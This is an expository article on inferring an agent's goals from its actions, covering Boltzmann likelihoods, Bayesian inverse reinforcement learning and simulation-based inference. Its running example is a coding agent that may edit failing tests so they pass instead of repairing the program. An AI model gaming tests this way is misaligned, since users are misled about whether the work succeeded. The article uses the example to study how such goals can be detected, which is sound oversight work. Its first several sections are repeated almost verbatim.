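# Inferring an AI agent's goals from its actions, and reporting the uncertainty honestly

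## Goals, actions and Bayes' rule

Goal inference means working out what an agent is pursuing from a record of its actions. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or software. Psychologists study the problem because people solve it constantly without noticing. Engineers study it because a machine that can infer a goal by watching somebody does not need a programmer to specify it. Both groups have used Bayes' rule. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, calculates how probable each one makes the recorded actions, and ends with a probability for each goal.

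AI agents are a newer subject for the method. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large trained model, that carries out a task over many steps by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails some automatic tests. The agent can repair the program, or it can edit the tests so that they pass while the program stays broken. If the log shows mostly repairs and a couple of edited tests, the user has to work out whether the agent was trying to produce a working program or only to pass the tests.

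### Why an observer may have only actions

The user in this example has little besides the log. Many companies that sell access to large models don't release the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but the seller may show customers only a summary, and the written reasoning may not match the computation that led to the action. An investigator who arrives after an accident may find only a list of commands. Goals aren't labelled in the weights, so even someone with full access who claims to have found one there has to check it against the model's behaviour.

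People who watch other machines have long worked under this limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers a drone that flies past an adversary's radar. The drone's operators choose its manoeuvres and record the radar's responses, but have no other information about it. Card players are in a similar position. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) suggests that a poker program could win more from human opponents by inferring what each one values, including a fondness for certain hands.

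### Decision problems and the value of an action

To infer an agent's goals from its actions, an observer first needs a model of how goals lead to actions. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which describes an agent making a sequence of choices. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function assigns a numerical score to states, actions or outcomes, and represents what the agent pursues. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The rule may be random, such as "repair with probability 0.7, edit with probability 0.3".

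The policy is how the agent behaves, and the observer sees samples of it. The reward function is a hypothesis about why the agent behaves that way. Below, a candidate goal means one reward function from the set the observer is willing to consider.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates the idea with golf. The state consists of the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The reward for each stroke is −1. Where the ball ends up depends partly on luck.

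A sensible golfer does not judge a shot by its immediate cost, which is the same for every shot. What counts is the cost of this stroke plus all the strokes it is likely to leave. The action value Q(s, a) captures that: it is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. It satisfies an equation that refers back to itself,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

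Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′. The maximum is the value of the best action available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29.

If a lake lies in front of the green, a golfer can play a bold shot across the water or a cautious shot to the near bank. Each stroke counts the same whenever it is played, so γ is 1. Half the time, the bold shot leaves one putt, and half the time it lands in the lake and leaves five more strokes. Its value is −(1 + ½·1 + ½·5) = −4. The cautious shot always leaves two more strokes, so its value is −3. For a golfer who wants a low score, the cautious shot is therefore better by one stroke on average. A golfer who wants applause has a different reward function and may well prefer the bold shot.

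Action values matter for a coding agent for the same reason. Reading a source file brings no reward in itself, but it has a high Q under the goal of a working program because of what it leads to.

### The Boltzmann rule

A behavioural model is the assumed link from a goal to a policy. In the simplest one, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q, so every other action has a probability of zero. If a cautious golfer goes for the green even once, the observer must permanently rule out the goal of a low score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares the economists' and the computer scientists' versions of the problem, describes the same difficulty in data on people. Different individuals in the same observed state typically choose differently, and a deterministic rule cannot account for this.

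Most work on goal inference therefore uses a softer link, the Boltzmann rule (also known as softmax, or multinomial logit in economics):

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each action is its exp(β Q) divided by the sum of exp(β Q) over all available actions. The number β, called the precision, sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher values. At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random. As β grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the best action, and in the limit it always does, like the perfect optimiser. With β = 1, the golfer above plays safe with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.73.

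Under this rule, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their Q values). Adding 10 to every Q value therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every Q value has the same effect as doubling β, so a value for β means little without knowing the units of the reward. The rule gives every action a nonzero probability, so a single action that fits a goal poorly makes that goal less probable without ruling it out.

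There are competing explanations for why an agent would choose this way, and they give β different meanings. Ramachandran and Amir treat β (which they write as α) as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to pick good actions, so in their account the randomness is error. Economists derived the same formula differently. In Rawat and Rust's description, each action has some extra value that the agent can see and the observer cannot, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest total value. If these hidden extras follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the agent's choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, with β = 1/σ. The randomness then comes from what the observer doesn't know. One training method for AI systems adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, and the policy that maximises reward plus bonus also follows the rule.

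If the coding agent is pursuing a working program but occasionally edits a test, the edits may be lapses, or the tests may have been wrong and the agent had a good reason to change them that the log does not record. The formula is the same in both cases, but the Q values that go into it differ slightly. An agent that expects to have such unrecorded reasons in the future will plan to act on them, so a smoothed maximum replaces the plain one in the equation for Q. Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as Ramachandran and Amir formulated it, keeps the plain maximum, and so describes an agent that makes mistakes but plans as if it never will.

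### Bayes' rule for a run of actions

With a behavioural model in hand the observer can turn the reasoning round. Three probabilities are involved. The prior P(g) is how probable the observer takes candidate goal g to be before seeing any actions. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if g were the true goal. The posterior is the probability of g after the actions have come in, and Bayes' rule says that it is proportional to the other two multiplied together:

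P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

Each factor after the prior comes from the Boltzmann rule, using the Q values for goal g. Dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two candidates, it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of one goal's probability to the other's. The sum over candidates then cancels, and each action multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability under the first goal to its probability under the second.

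The likelihood is the probability of the record given a goal, though people often misread it as the probability of the goal. A goal can make the record improbable and still be much more probable than the other candidates, because the record is even less probable under them.

To multiply the factors together, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to collect reward, not experimenting to find out how the world works, and that its policy stays the same throughout, whatever it has done or seen earlier. Under these assumptions the order of the actions doesn't matter, so two edited tests at the start of the log count as much as two at the end.

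The inference also assumes that the agent is simply doing the task, not performing for an audience. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, tested this with sixty online participants, who moved through a small grid with three possible goal squares. Some had only to reach the right square, while others had to show a partner where it was. On trials where the route could reveal the goal, the second group took the revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the first group. An observer who applies the ordinary Boltzmann rule to someone who is showing therefore uses the wrong likelihood. In this experiment the error would do little harm, because the demonstrators were trying to help, but it could do more if an agent wanted to leave a false impression.

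The observer also has to choose a prior over rewards, and this choice does not come from the agent's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior if the observer knows nothing about the rewards. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they prefer a prior concentrated near zero. For a task with a definite end point, they suggest a prior that makes low rewards likely in nearly all states and high rewards likely in a few.

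### A coding agent and eight hard tasks

In a numerical example, the coding agent faces eight hard tasks, and in each it either repairs the program or edits the failing test. The observer considers two goals, a working program (W) and passing tests (T). Under W, repairing has a Q value 1 unit higher than editing. Under T, editing is 1 unit higher, perhaps because it is much less work. The agent repairs six times and edits twice.

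With β = 1, the agent repairs with probability 0.73 and edits with probability 0.27 under W, and the probabilities are reversed under T. The ratio of these probabilities, before rounding, is e, about 2.72. So each repair multiplies the odds of W against T by e, and each edit divides them by e. If the observer started with even odds, then after six repairs and two edits the odds are e⁴, about 55 to 1 in favour of W, and P(W) = 0.98.

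The full likelihoods lead to the same conclusion. W gives this sequence of eight choices a probability of about 0.011, and T gives it about 0.0002. Both are small because any exact sequence of eight choices tends to be improbable, but only their ratio matters when comparing W with T.

The prior can change the answer a lot. An observer who thought beforehand that only one such agent in a hundred pursued W would multiply odds of 1 to 99 by the same factor of 55 and get P(W) = 0.36. The prior is explicit, so anyone can see the source of this disagreement and argue about it.

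β is less conspicuous. The observer chose β = 1, and nobody had measured it. Here is what happens to the same eight choices, from even prior odds, under other values.

| β | Each repair multiplies the odds of W by | Odds of W after eight tasks | P(W) | Probability of the sequence under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.0061 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 2,981 to 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0066 |

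Every row uses the same log, and the results differ only because of the assumption about how closely the agent's choices track its values. A reader would want more evidence at 73 per cent but consider the question closed at 99.97 per cent. At low β the agent chooses erratically, so six repairs out of eight are weak evidence of its goal. The same surplus of four repairs is overwhelming evidence at high β, because the agent then seldom departs from its preference.

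Eight binary choices are too few to determine β. As the last column shows, the sequence is most probable under W when β is near 1.1, the value that makes repairs three times as likely as edits, but the other values in the table give it more than half that probability. An observer can therefore treat both β and the goal as unknown, give the three values of β equal weight under each goal, and average the likelihoods. This yields odds of about 9.8 to 1 and P(W) = 0.91, which is more cautious than 0.98 but still depends on which three values were chosen.

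## Goals, actions and Bayes' rule

Goal inference means working out what an agent is pursuing from a record of its actions. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or software. Psychologists study the problem because people solve it constantly without noticing. Engineers study it because a machine that can infer a goal by watching someone does not need a programmer to specify it. Both groups have used Bayes' rule. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, calculates how probable the recorded actions would be under each one, and ends with a probability for every goal.

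The method has been applied to AI agents more recently. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large trained model, that carries out a task over many steps by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. Suppose a user gives a coding agent several programs that fail automatic tests and asks it to fix them. The agent can repair a program, or it can edit the test until it passes, which leaves the program broken. If the user later finds mostly repairs and a couple of edited tests in the log, they have to infer whether the agent was trying to produce working programs or only to pass the tests.

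### Why an observer may have only actions

The user in this example has little besides the log. Many companies that sell access to large models don't release the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but the seller may show customers only a summary, and the written reasoning need not match the computation that led to the action. An investigator who arrives after an accident may have only a list of commands. Even someone with full access can't read a goal directly from the weights, and would have to check any goal they claimed to find there against the model's behaviour.

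People who watch other machines have long faced this limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers a drone that flies past an adversary's radar. The drone's operators choose its manoeuvres and observe the radar's responses, but have no other information about the radar. Card players are in a similar position. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) suggests that a poker program could do better against human opponents by inferring what each of them values, including a fondness for certain hands.

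### Decision problems and the value of an action

Inferring an agent's goals from its actions requires a model of how goals lead to actions. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which describes an agent making a sequence of choices. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, and represents what the agent pursues. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The rule may be random, such as "repair with probability 0.7, edit with probability 0.3".

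An agent's policy is how it behaves, and the observer sees samples of that behavior. A reward function is a hypothesis about why the agent behaves that way. A candidate goal is one of the reward functions the observer is willing to consider.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates the idea with golf. The state consists of the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and shot. Where the ball ends up depends partly on luck. The reward for each stroke is −1.

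A sensible golfer does not judge a shot by its immediate cost, which is the same for every shot. What counts is the cost of this stroke plus all the strokes it is likely to leave. The action value Q(s, a) captures that: it is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. It satisfies an equation that refers back to itself:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

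Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′. The maximum picks out the best action available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29.

Every stroke in golf counts equally, so γ is 1. Suppose there is a lake in front of the green. A bold shot across the water leaves one putt half the time, but otherwise lands in the lake and leaves five more strokes. Its value is −(1 + ½·1 + ½·5) = −4. A cautious shot to the near bank always leaves two more strokes, so its value is −3. For a golfer who wants a low score, the cautious shot is better by one stroke on average. A golfer who wants applause has a different reward function, under which the bold shot may well have the higher value.

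Action values matter for a coding agent for the same reason. Reading a source file earns no reward in itself, but it has a high Q under the goal of a working program because it helps the agent reach that goal.

### The Boltzmann rule

A behavioural model is the assumed link from a goal to a policy. The simplest one has the agent always take the action with the highest Q. If a careful golfer goes for the green just once, the observer must permanently rule out the goal of a low score, because the model gave that shot a probability of zero under that goal. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the same difficulty in data on people in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares economists' and computer scientists' versions of the inference problem. Different people in the same observed state typically choose differently, which a deterministic rule cannot explain.

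Most work on goal inference therefore uses a softer link, the Boltzmann rule (softmax to computer scientists, multinomial logit to economists):

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each action is its exp(β Q) divided by the sum of exp(β Q) over all available actions. The precision β sets how strongly the agent's choice depends on the values Q. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β grows, the best action becomes more probable, and in the limit the agent is a perfect optimiser. With β = 1, the golfer above plays safe with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.73.

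Under this rule, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their Q values). Adding the same number to every Q value therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every Q value has the same effect as doubling β, so a value for β means little without the units of the reward. No action gets a probability of zero, so a single choice that is odd for a goal makes that goal less probable without ruling it out.

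The Boltzmann rule has competing justifications, which give β different meanings. Ramachandran and Amir treat β (which they write as α) as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose good actions, so the randomness represents the agent's errors. Economists derived the same formula differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. In this derivation, each action has some extra value that the agent can see and the observer cannot, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest total value. If these hidden extras follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the agent's choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, with β = 1/σ. The randomness then reflects what the observer doesn't know. A third justification comes from a method of training AI systems that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus also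 follows the rule.

If the coding agent occasionally edits a test while pursuing a working program, the edits may be lapses. The tests may also have been wrong, giving the agent a good reason to change them that the log does not record. The formula is the same in either case, but the Q values differ slightly. An agent that expects future actions to have benefits the log does not record will plan to take advantage of them, so the maximum in the equation for Q is replaced by a smoothed version. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir keep the plain maximum, which amounts to assuming that the agent errs but plans as if it never will.

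### Bayes' rule for a run of actions

With a behavioural model in hand the observer can turn the reasoning round. The prior P(g) is how probable the observer takes candidate goal g to be before seeing any actions. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if g were the true goal. The posterior is the probability of g once the actions are in, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

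P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

Each factor after the prior comes from the Boltzmann rule, using the Q values for goal g. Dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two candidates, it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of one probability to the other. Each action multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two goals, and the sum over candidates cancels.

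The likelihood is the probability of the record given a goal, though people often misread it as the probability of the goal. A goal can make the record improbable and still end up far more probable than the other candidates, because they make the record even less probable.

Multiplying the factors together requires some assumptions, which Ramachandran and Amir spell out. They assume that the agent is trying to collect reward rather than experimenting to find out how the world works, and that its policy stays the same whatever it has done or seen earlier. The order of the choices then doesn't matter, so two edited tests at the start of the log count as much as two at the end.

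The method also assumes that the agent is only pursuing its goal, not performing for an audience. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with people in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016. They gave sixty online participants a small grid with three possible goal squares. Some participants only had to reach the right square, while others had to show a partner where it was. For the goals where a choice of route could remove doubt about the destination, participants who were showing took the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest. An observer who applies the ordinary Boltzmann rule to someone who is showing therefore uses the wrong likelihood. The error would do little harm here because the demonstrators were trying to help, but it could be harmful if a demonstrator meant to mislead.

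The observer must also choose a prior over rewards, which does not come from the agent's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution when the observer knows nothing about the rewards. When most states probably have negligible rewards, they prefer a prior concentrated near zero. For a planning task with a definite end point, they suggest a prior under which nearly all states are likely to have low rewards and a few to have high ones.

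### A coding agent and eight hard tasks

Suppose the coding agent faces eight hard tasks, and in each it either repairs the program or edits the failing test. The observer considers two possible goals, a working program (W) and passing tests (T). Under W, repairing has a Q value 1 unit higher than editing. Under T, editing has a Q value 1 unit higher than repairing, perhaps because it takes much less work. The agent repairs six times and edits twice.

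With β = 1, the agent repairs with probability 0.73 and edits with probability 0.27 under W, and these probabilities are reversed under T. Their ratio is e, about 2.72, so each repair multiplies the odds of W against T by e, and each edit divides them by e. Six repairs and two edits therefore multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 55. If the observer started with even odds, they are now about 55 to 1 in favour of W, and P(W) = 0.98.

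The probability of this particular sequence of eight choices is about 0.011 under W and about 0.0002 under T. Both are small, as the probability of an exact sequence usually is, but only their ratio matters for comparing W with T.

The prior can change the answer a lot. An observer who thought beforehand that only one such agent in a hundred pursued W would multiply odds of 1 to 99 by the same likelihood ratio of 55 and get P(W) = 0.36. At least anyone can see the prior and argue about it.

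β is less conspicuous. The observer chose β = 1 without measuring anything. Here is what happens to the same eight choices, from even prior odds, under other values.

| β | Each repair multiplies the odds of W by | Odds of W after eight tasks | P(W) | Probability of the sequence under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.0061 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 2,981 to 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0066 |

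Every row uses the same log. The probability is 73 per cent in one row and 99.97 per cent in another only because the rows make different assumptions about β, or how closely the agent's choices track its values. A reader would want more evidence after seeing the first figure but consider the question closed after seeing the second. At low β the agent chooses erratically, so six repairs out of eight are weak evidence of its preference. The same surplus of four repairs is overwhelming evidence at high β, because the agent then seldom departs from its preference.

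Eight binary choices are too few to determine β. The last column shows that the sequence is most probable under W when β is near 1.1, the value that makes repairs three times as likely as edits, but the probabilities in the outer rows are more than half as large. An observer can treat β as unknown as well, give the three values equal weight under each goal, and average the likelihoods. This gives odds of about 9.8 to 1 and P(W) = 0.91, which is more cautious than 0.98 but still depends on which values of β the observer chose to include.

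### Where the method came from

Economists were inferring preferences from sequences of choices by the 1980s. Computer scientists took up the problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from a policy or from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent to find a good policy for a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave several procedures for IRL and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that picks the one under which the observed policy outperforms suboptimal policies by the widest margin.

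A Bayesian can consider several explanations of an agent's actions at once. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an agent keeps heading for one state, from which chance either moves it to one of two others or leaves it where it is. The agent may like that state, or it may like one of the other two. A posterior can assign a probability to each of these three explanations, whereas a single best answer would discard two of them.

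Computing such a posterior exactly is hard when the reward function has a separate number for every state, so they sampled from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions, which requires only the ratio of probabilities between successive points. (For some behavioural models, the likelihood can't be written down either and has to be approximated by simulation.) They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent. One had learned a close-to-optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, which doesn't match the Boltzmann rule. For both, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is good evidence that the inference can work even when the agent doesn't quite fit the assumed model, though only in small artificial worlds whose rules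 the observer already knows.

The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had proposed the Bayesian version a little earlier, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), as an account of how people infer one another's goals. Their 2009 paper tested it under the name inverse planning. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. Every so often the animation stopped and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

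Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated B as less likely, even before the alien had moved towards another goal. Bayes' rule also lowers the probability of B, because an agent heading there would probably have used the gap. Across all 99 animations, predictions from the best version of the model, which allowed the alien to change its goal now and then, correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings.

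That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because a crude rule that used only the alien's latest move reached 0.96. Better evidence comes from a handful of animations in which the latest moves pointed equally to A and B but the earlier path did not. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these animations, as the full model does, while the crude rule rated them equally likely. The correlations measure how well the model matches human observers, who could all be wrong in the same way, so they don't show how well it finds anyone's real goal.

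The experiments also bear on β, because Baker and colleagues had to estimate how noisy people took the alien to be. A model that allowed only one fixed goal fitted the ratings best at β = 0.5. When the model let the alien change its goal, the best value rose to 2. The fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise, so its lower β was compensating for the changes of goal it left out. In a second experiment, other participants judged the alien's goals in retrospect, after hearing that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. The best β for the changing-goal model dropped to 0.5, and the same kind of evidence changed people's judgments less. Baker and colleagues concede that the harder task may explain part of that drop. Still, people seem to draw weaker conclusions from an agent's actions when they take it to be erratic, which matches the pattern in the table above.

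Researchers have since applied the method well beyond mazes. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps study that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use Boltzmann likelihoods to help a robot infer a household task from one to three demonstrations. There are too many possible tasks to list, so a model trained on images and text proposes candidates as short programs. A planner then scores how rational the demonstration would be for each candidate. Compared with planners that skipped the scoring, the robot's success rate on new layouts and objects was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three.

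### The best fit and the stated probability

Of the candidate goals, W best fits the coding agent's actions at every positive β, because the log contains more repairs than edits. Knowing the best-fitting goal is enough for some purposes. For example, a robot that has to lay the table needs a good guess about what its owner wants, and success at the task will show whether the guess was right.

A probability can be calculated correctly and still not deserve belief. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home either for a grocery to the north-east or for work to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, one starting north through a park and the other starting east. An observer who assumes efficient walking and sees the person set off east rates the two destinations equally likely. But this person always goes to the grocery through the park,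 so an observer who had watched earlier walks would infer that they were going to work. The first observer reasoned correctly from a behavioural model that left out the habit. Lowering β would not have helped, because it allows for random deviations from efficient walking, and a habit is not random.

Krishnamurthy is sceptical even about naming a best fit, because many utility functions predict exactly the same choices and no amount of data will separate them. Krishnamurthy first tests whether the behaviour is consistent with maximising any utility function at all, then reports the whole set of functions that fit the observations. The eight-task calculation did not include that test. It divided all the probability between W and T, on the assumption that the agent pursued one of them.

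Suppose that half of a large group of coding agents pursue W and half pursue T, and that an observer reports a 0.98 probability of W for each agent that repaired six programs out of eight. The 0.98 deserves belief if about 98 in every hundred of those agents pursue W. That will happen if the agents really choose with β = 1. If they choose with β = 0.25, only 73 in a hundred will pursue W. The observer will still have named the likelier goal for every agent, but will have been wrong about 27 in a hundred, when the reported probability implied two.

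## How simulation-based inference fits models of human behaviour

The Boltzmann rule gave the coding agent's observer a formula for the probability of every action. Many models of human behaviour have no such formula. A cognitive model is a small program that imitates how a person might perform a task. Psychologists can run it as often as they like under any settings, but they often can't calculate how probable a particular person's data would be under those settings. Simulation-based inference (SBI) works out a posterior from the runs alone.

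### Models that only run forwards

*Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple game that has this problem. The player sees three coloured arrows, each pointing left or right, and earns rewards by pressing the key that matches the direction of the correct colour's arrow. The correct colour changes unpredictably. In the model, the player keeps a running value for each colour, uses those values to pick a colour, presses the matching key, and then updates that colour's value based on the result.

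The data contain the key presses but not the colours. If two arrows pointed left and the player pressed left, the data don't show which colour the player followed, or which value changed as a result. Later choices depend on that value, so an exact likelihood would have to add up the probabilities of all the colour sequences that could have produced the key presses. With two candidate colours on each of 100 trials, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, more than 10³⁰. Running the model doesn't require this sum, because the computer picks only one colour per trial.

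Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on a software library for SBI, write the general case as an integral:

p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, ξ | θ) dξ

Here x is the data, θ is the set of parameters the researcher wants to infer, and ξ is all the random numbers the program draws during a run. In goal inference, θ would include the goal parameters and other unknowns such as β. Each run uses one value of ξ, but the likelihood depends on all possible values, and a realistic simulator may draw thousands of random numbers per run.

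### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is the older way to avoid computing the integral. The researcher draws a value of θ from the prior, runs the simulator with it, and reduces the simulated data to a few summary numbers, such as averages. The researcher keeps that θ if these numbers are within a tolerance ε of the same summaries for the real data, and discards it otherwise. After many repetitions, the kept values are a sample from an approximate posterior.

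This works on the coding agent's eight hard tasks. Suppose that β = 1 and that a computer simulates 5,000 agents pursuing a working program (W) and 5,000 pursuing passing tests (T), in equal numbers because the prior odds are even. It counts each agent's repairs and keeps only the agents with exactly six, the number in the real log. On average it keeps about 1,546 W agents and 28 T agents. W's share is 0.98, the same as Bayes' rule gave, and the computer reaches it without calculating the probability of the log. Counting the repairs discards their order, but under that example's assumptions the order carried no information about the goal.

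If the computer allows a tolerance of one repair, and so also keeps agents with five or seven, about 4,069 pass instead of 1,574, but W's share falls to 0.95. *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), describes the same trade-off. A small tolerance, ε, gives an accurate posterior but rejects nearly every simulation, while a large one keeps more simulations but makes the posterior less accurate. ε can't be zero for continuous data such as response times, because no simulation will match them exactly. The researcher must also decide what counts as similar, which becomes harder as the data grow more complex.

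### Inferring a computer user's costs from search times

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, used ABC for inverse reinforcement learning when the observer can't see individual actions. Their motivating example is a commuter who chooses routes partly for the scenery. They asked whether an observer who knows only how long the commute took can learn anything about the commuter's taste in scenery.

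The first test used a version of this with simulated agents, which crossed a grid with several kinds of terrain to reach a goal in the centre. The observer knew where each agent started and how many steps it took, and had to infer how much it disliked each kind of terrain. On grids small enough to calculate the likelihood exactly, ABC inferred these dislikes about as accurately as the exact likelihood did.

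The human data came from an earlier study in which people searched drop-down menus for a particular item. The simulated user moves its gaze around the menu until it finds the item or gives up. It loses a point for every millisecond, gains 10,000 for selecting the item or correctly concluding that it is absent, and loses 10,000 for giving up when the item was there. Three parameters were unknown: how long each look at an item lasts, how long it takes to select an item with the mouse, and the probability of remembering the whole menu. The two durations count as reward parameters because they also determine how many points the user loses by looking and selecting, while the third parameter describes memory. This is only partly goal inference, because Kangasrääsiö and Kaski specified in advance that the main goal was to find the item quickly.

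The computer had to find the best search policy for each candidate θ by reinforcement learning before it could simulate any searches. This was too slow to repeat for thousands of randomly drawn values. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts how well an untried θ will match the data, and used it to decide where to simulate next. They measured the match by the mean and spread of the search times, separately for menus that did and did not contain the item.

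The most probable values were 260 milliseconds per look, 50 milliseconds to select an item and a 0.80 probability of remembering the menu. The posterior was clearer about the duration of a look than about the other two values. It also showed that longer looks could offset better memory, since a user with both would take about as long as a user with shorter looks and worse memory. The table compares simulated users who have these values with the real ones.

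| Average per search | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Time, item absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Eye movements, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Eye movements, item absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The times match well, but the fit was designed to match them. The fit did not use eye movements, and on those the simulated users are off by a quarter or more. The model gets the total time right with the wrong number of looks, which is a reason for caution about the 260-millisecond figure.

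### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) does not need the tolerance. Deistler and colleagues explain it with the example of a ball thrown with a fixed force at an unknown angle. A tailwind and some measurement error affect the recorded distance. The researcher draws 1,000 angles from the prior and simulates a distance for each. They then train a neural network, using only these simulated pairs, to take a distance and return a probability distribution over angles, q(θ | x). Finally, they give the trained network the recorded distance of the real throw.

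In the simplest version, the network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve. That would fail here because a ball can travel 13 metres after a low or high throw, but not after one in between. Deistler and colleagues instead use a normalising flow, a type of network that can represent distributions with several peaks.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs. In words, the network pays a penalty for each pair, and the penalty is large when it gave a low probability to the θ that really produced the data. The coding agent shows why this leads to the posterior. Of the simulated agents that made six repairs, 98.2 per cent were pursuing W. If the network outputs a probability q for W whenever it receives six repairs, its average loss on those agents is

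−0.982 log q − 0.018 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.145 at q = 0.9 and 0.166 at q = 0.9999. The lowest value, 0.090, is at q = 0.982. An overcautious q adds a small penalty for almost every agent, while an overconfident one adds a large penalty for the few that were pursuing T.

The same holds for any parameters and data. For a given x, the average loss is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

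where p is the true posterior. The entropy H(p) measures how spread out p is, and the network has no influence on it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, perfect training would yield the exact posterior for the chosen prior and simulator. Real training stops short of that, so researchers check the finished network on fresh simulations.

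### Summary networks and amortisation

One person's data may contain a hundred trials and another's a thousand. The usual way to handle this difference is to join two networks, as *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes. A summary network turns a data set of any size into a fixed number of values, and an inference network turns those values into a posterior. Researchers train both networks together, so the summaries come to contain whatever helps estimate θ, whereas in ABC researchers have to choose the summaries by hand.

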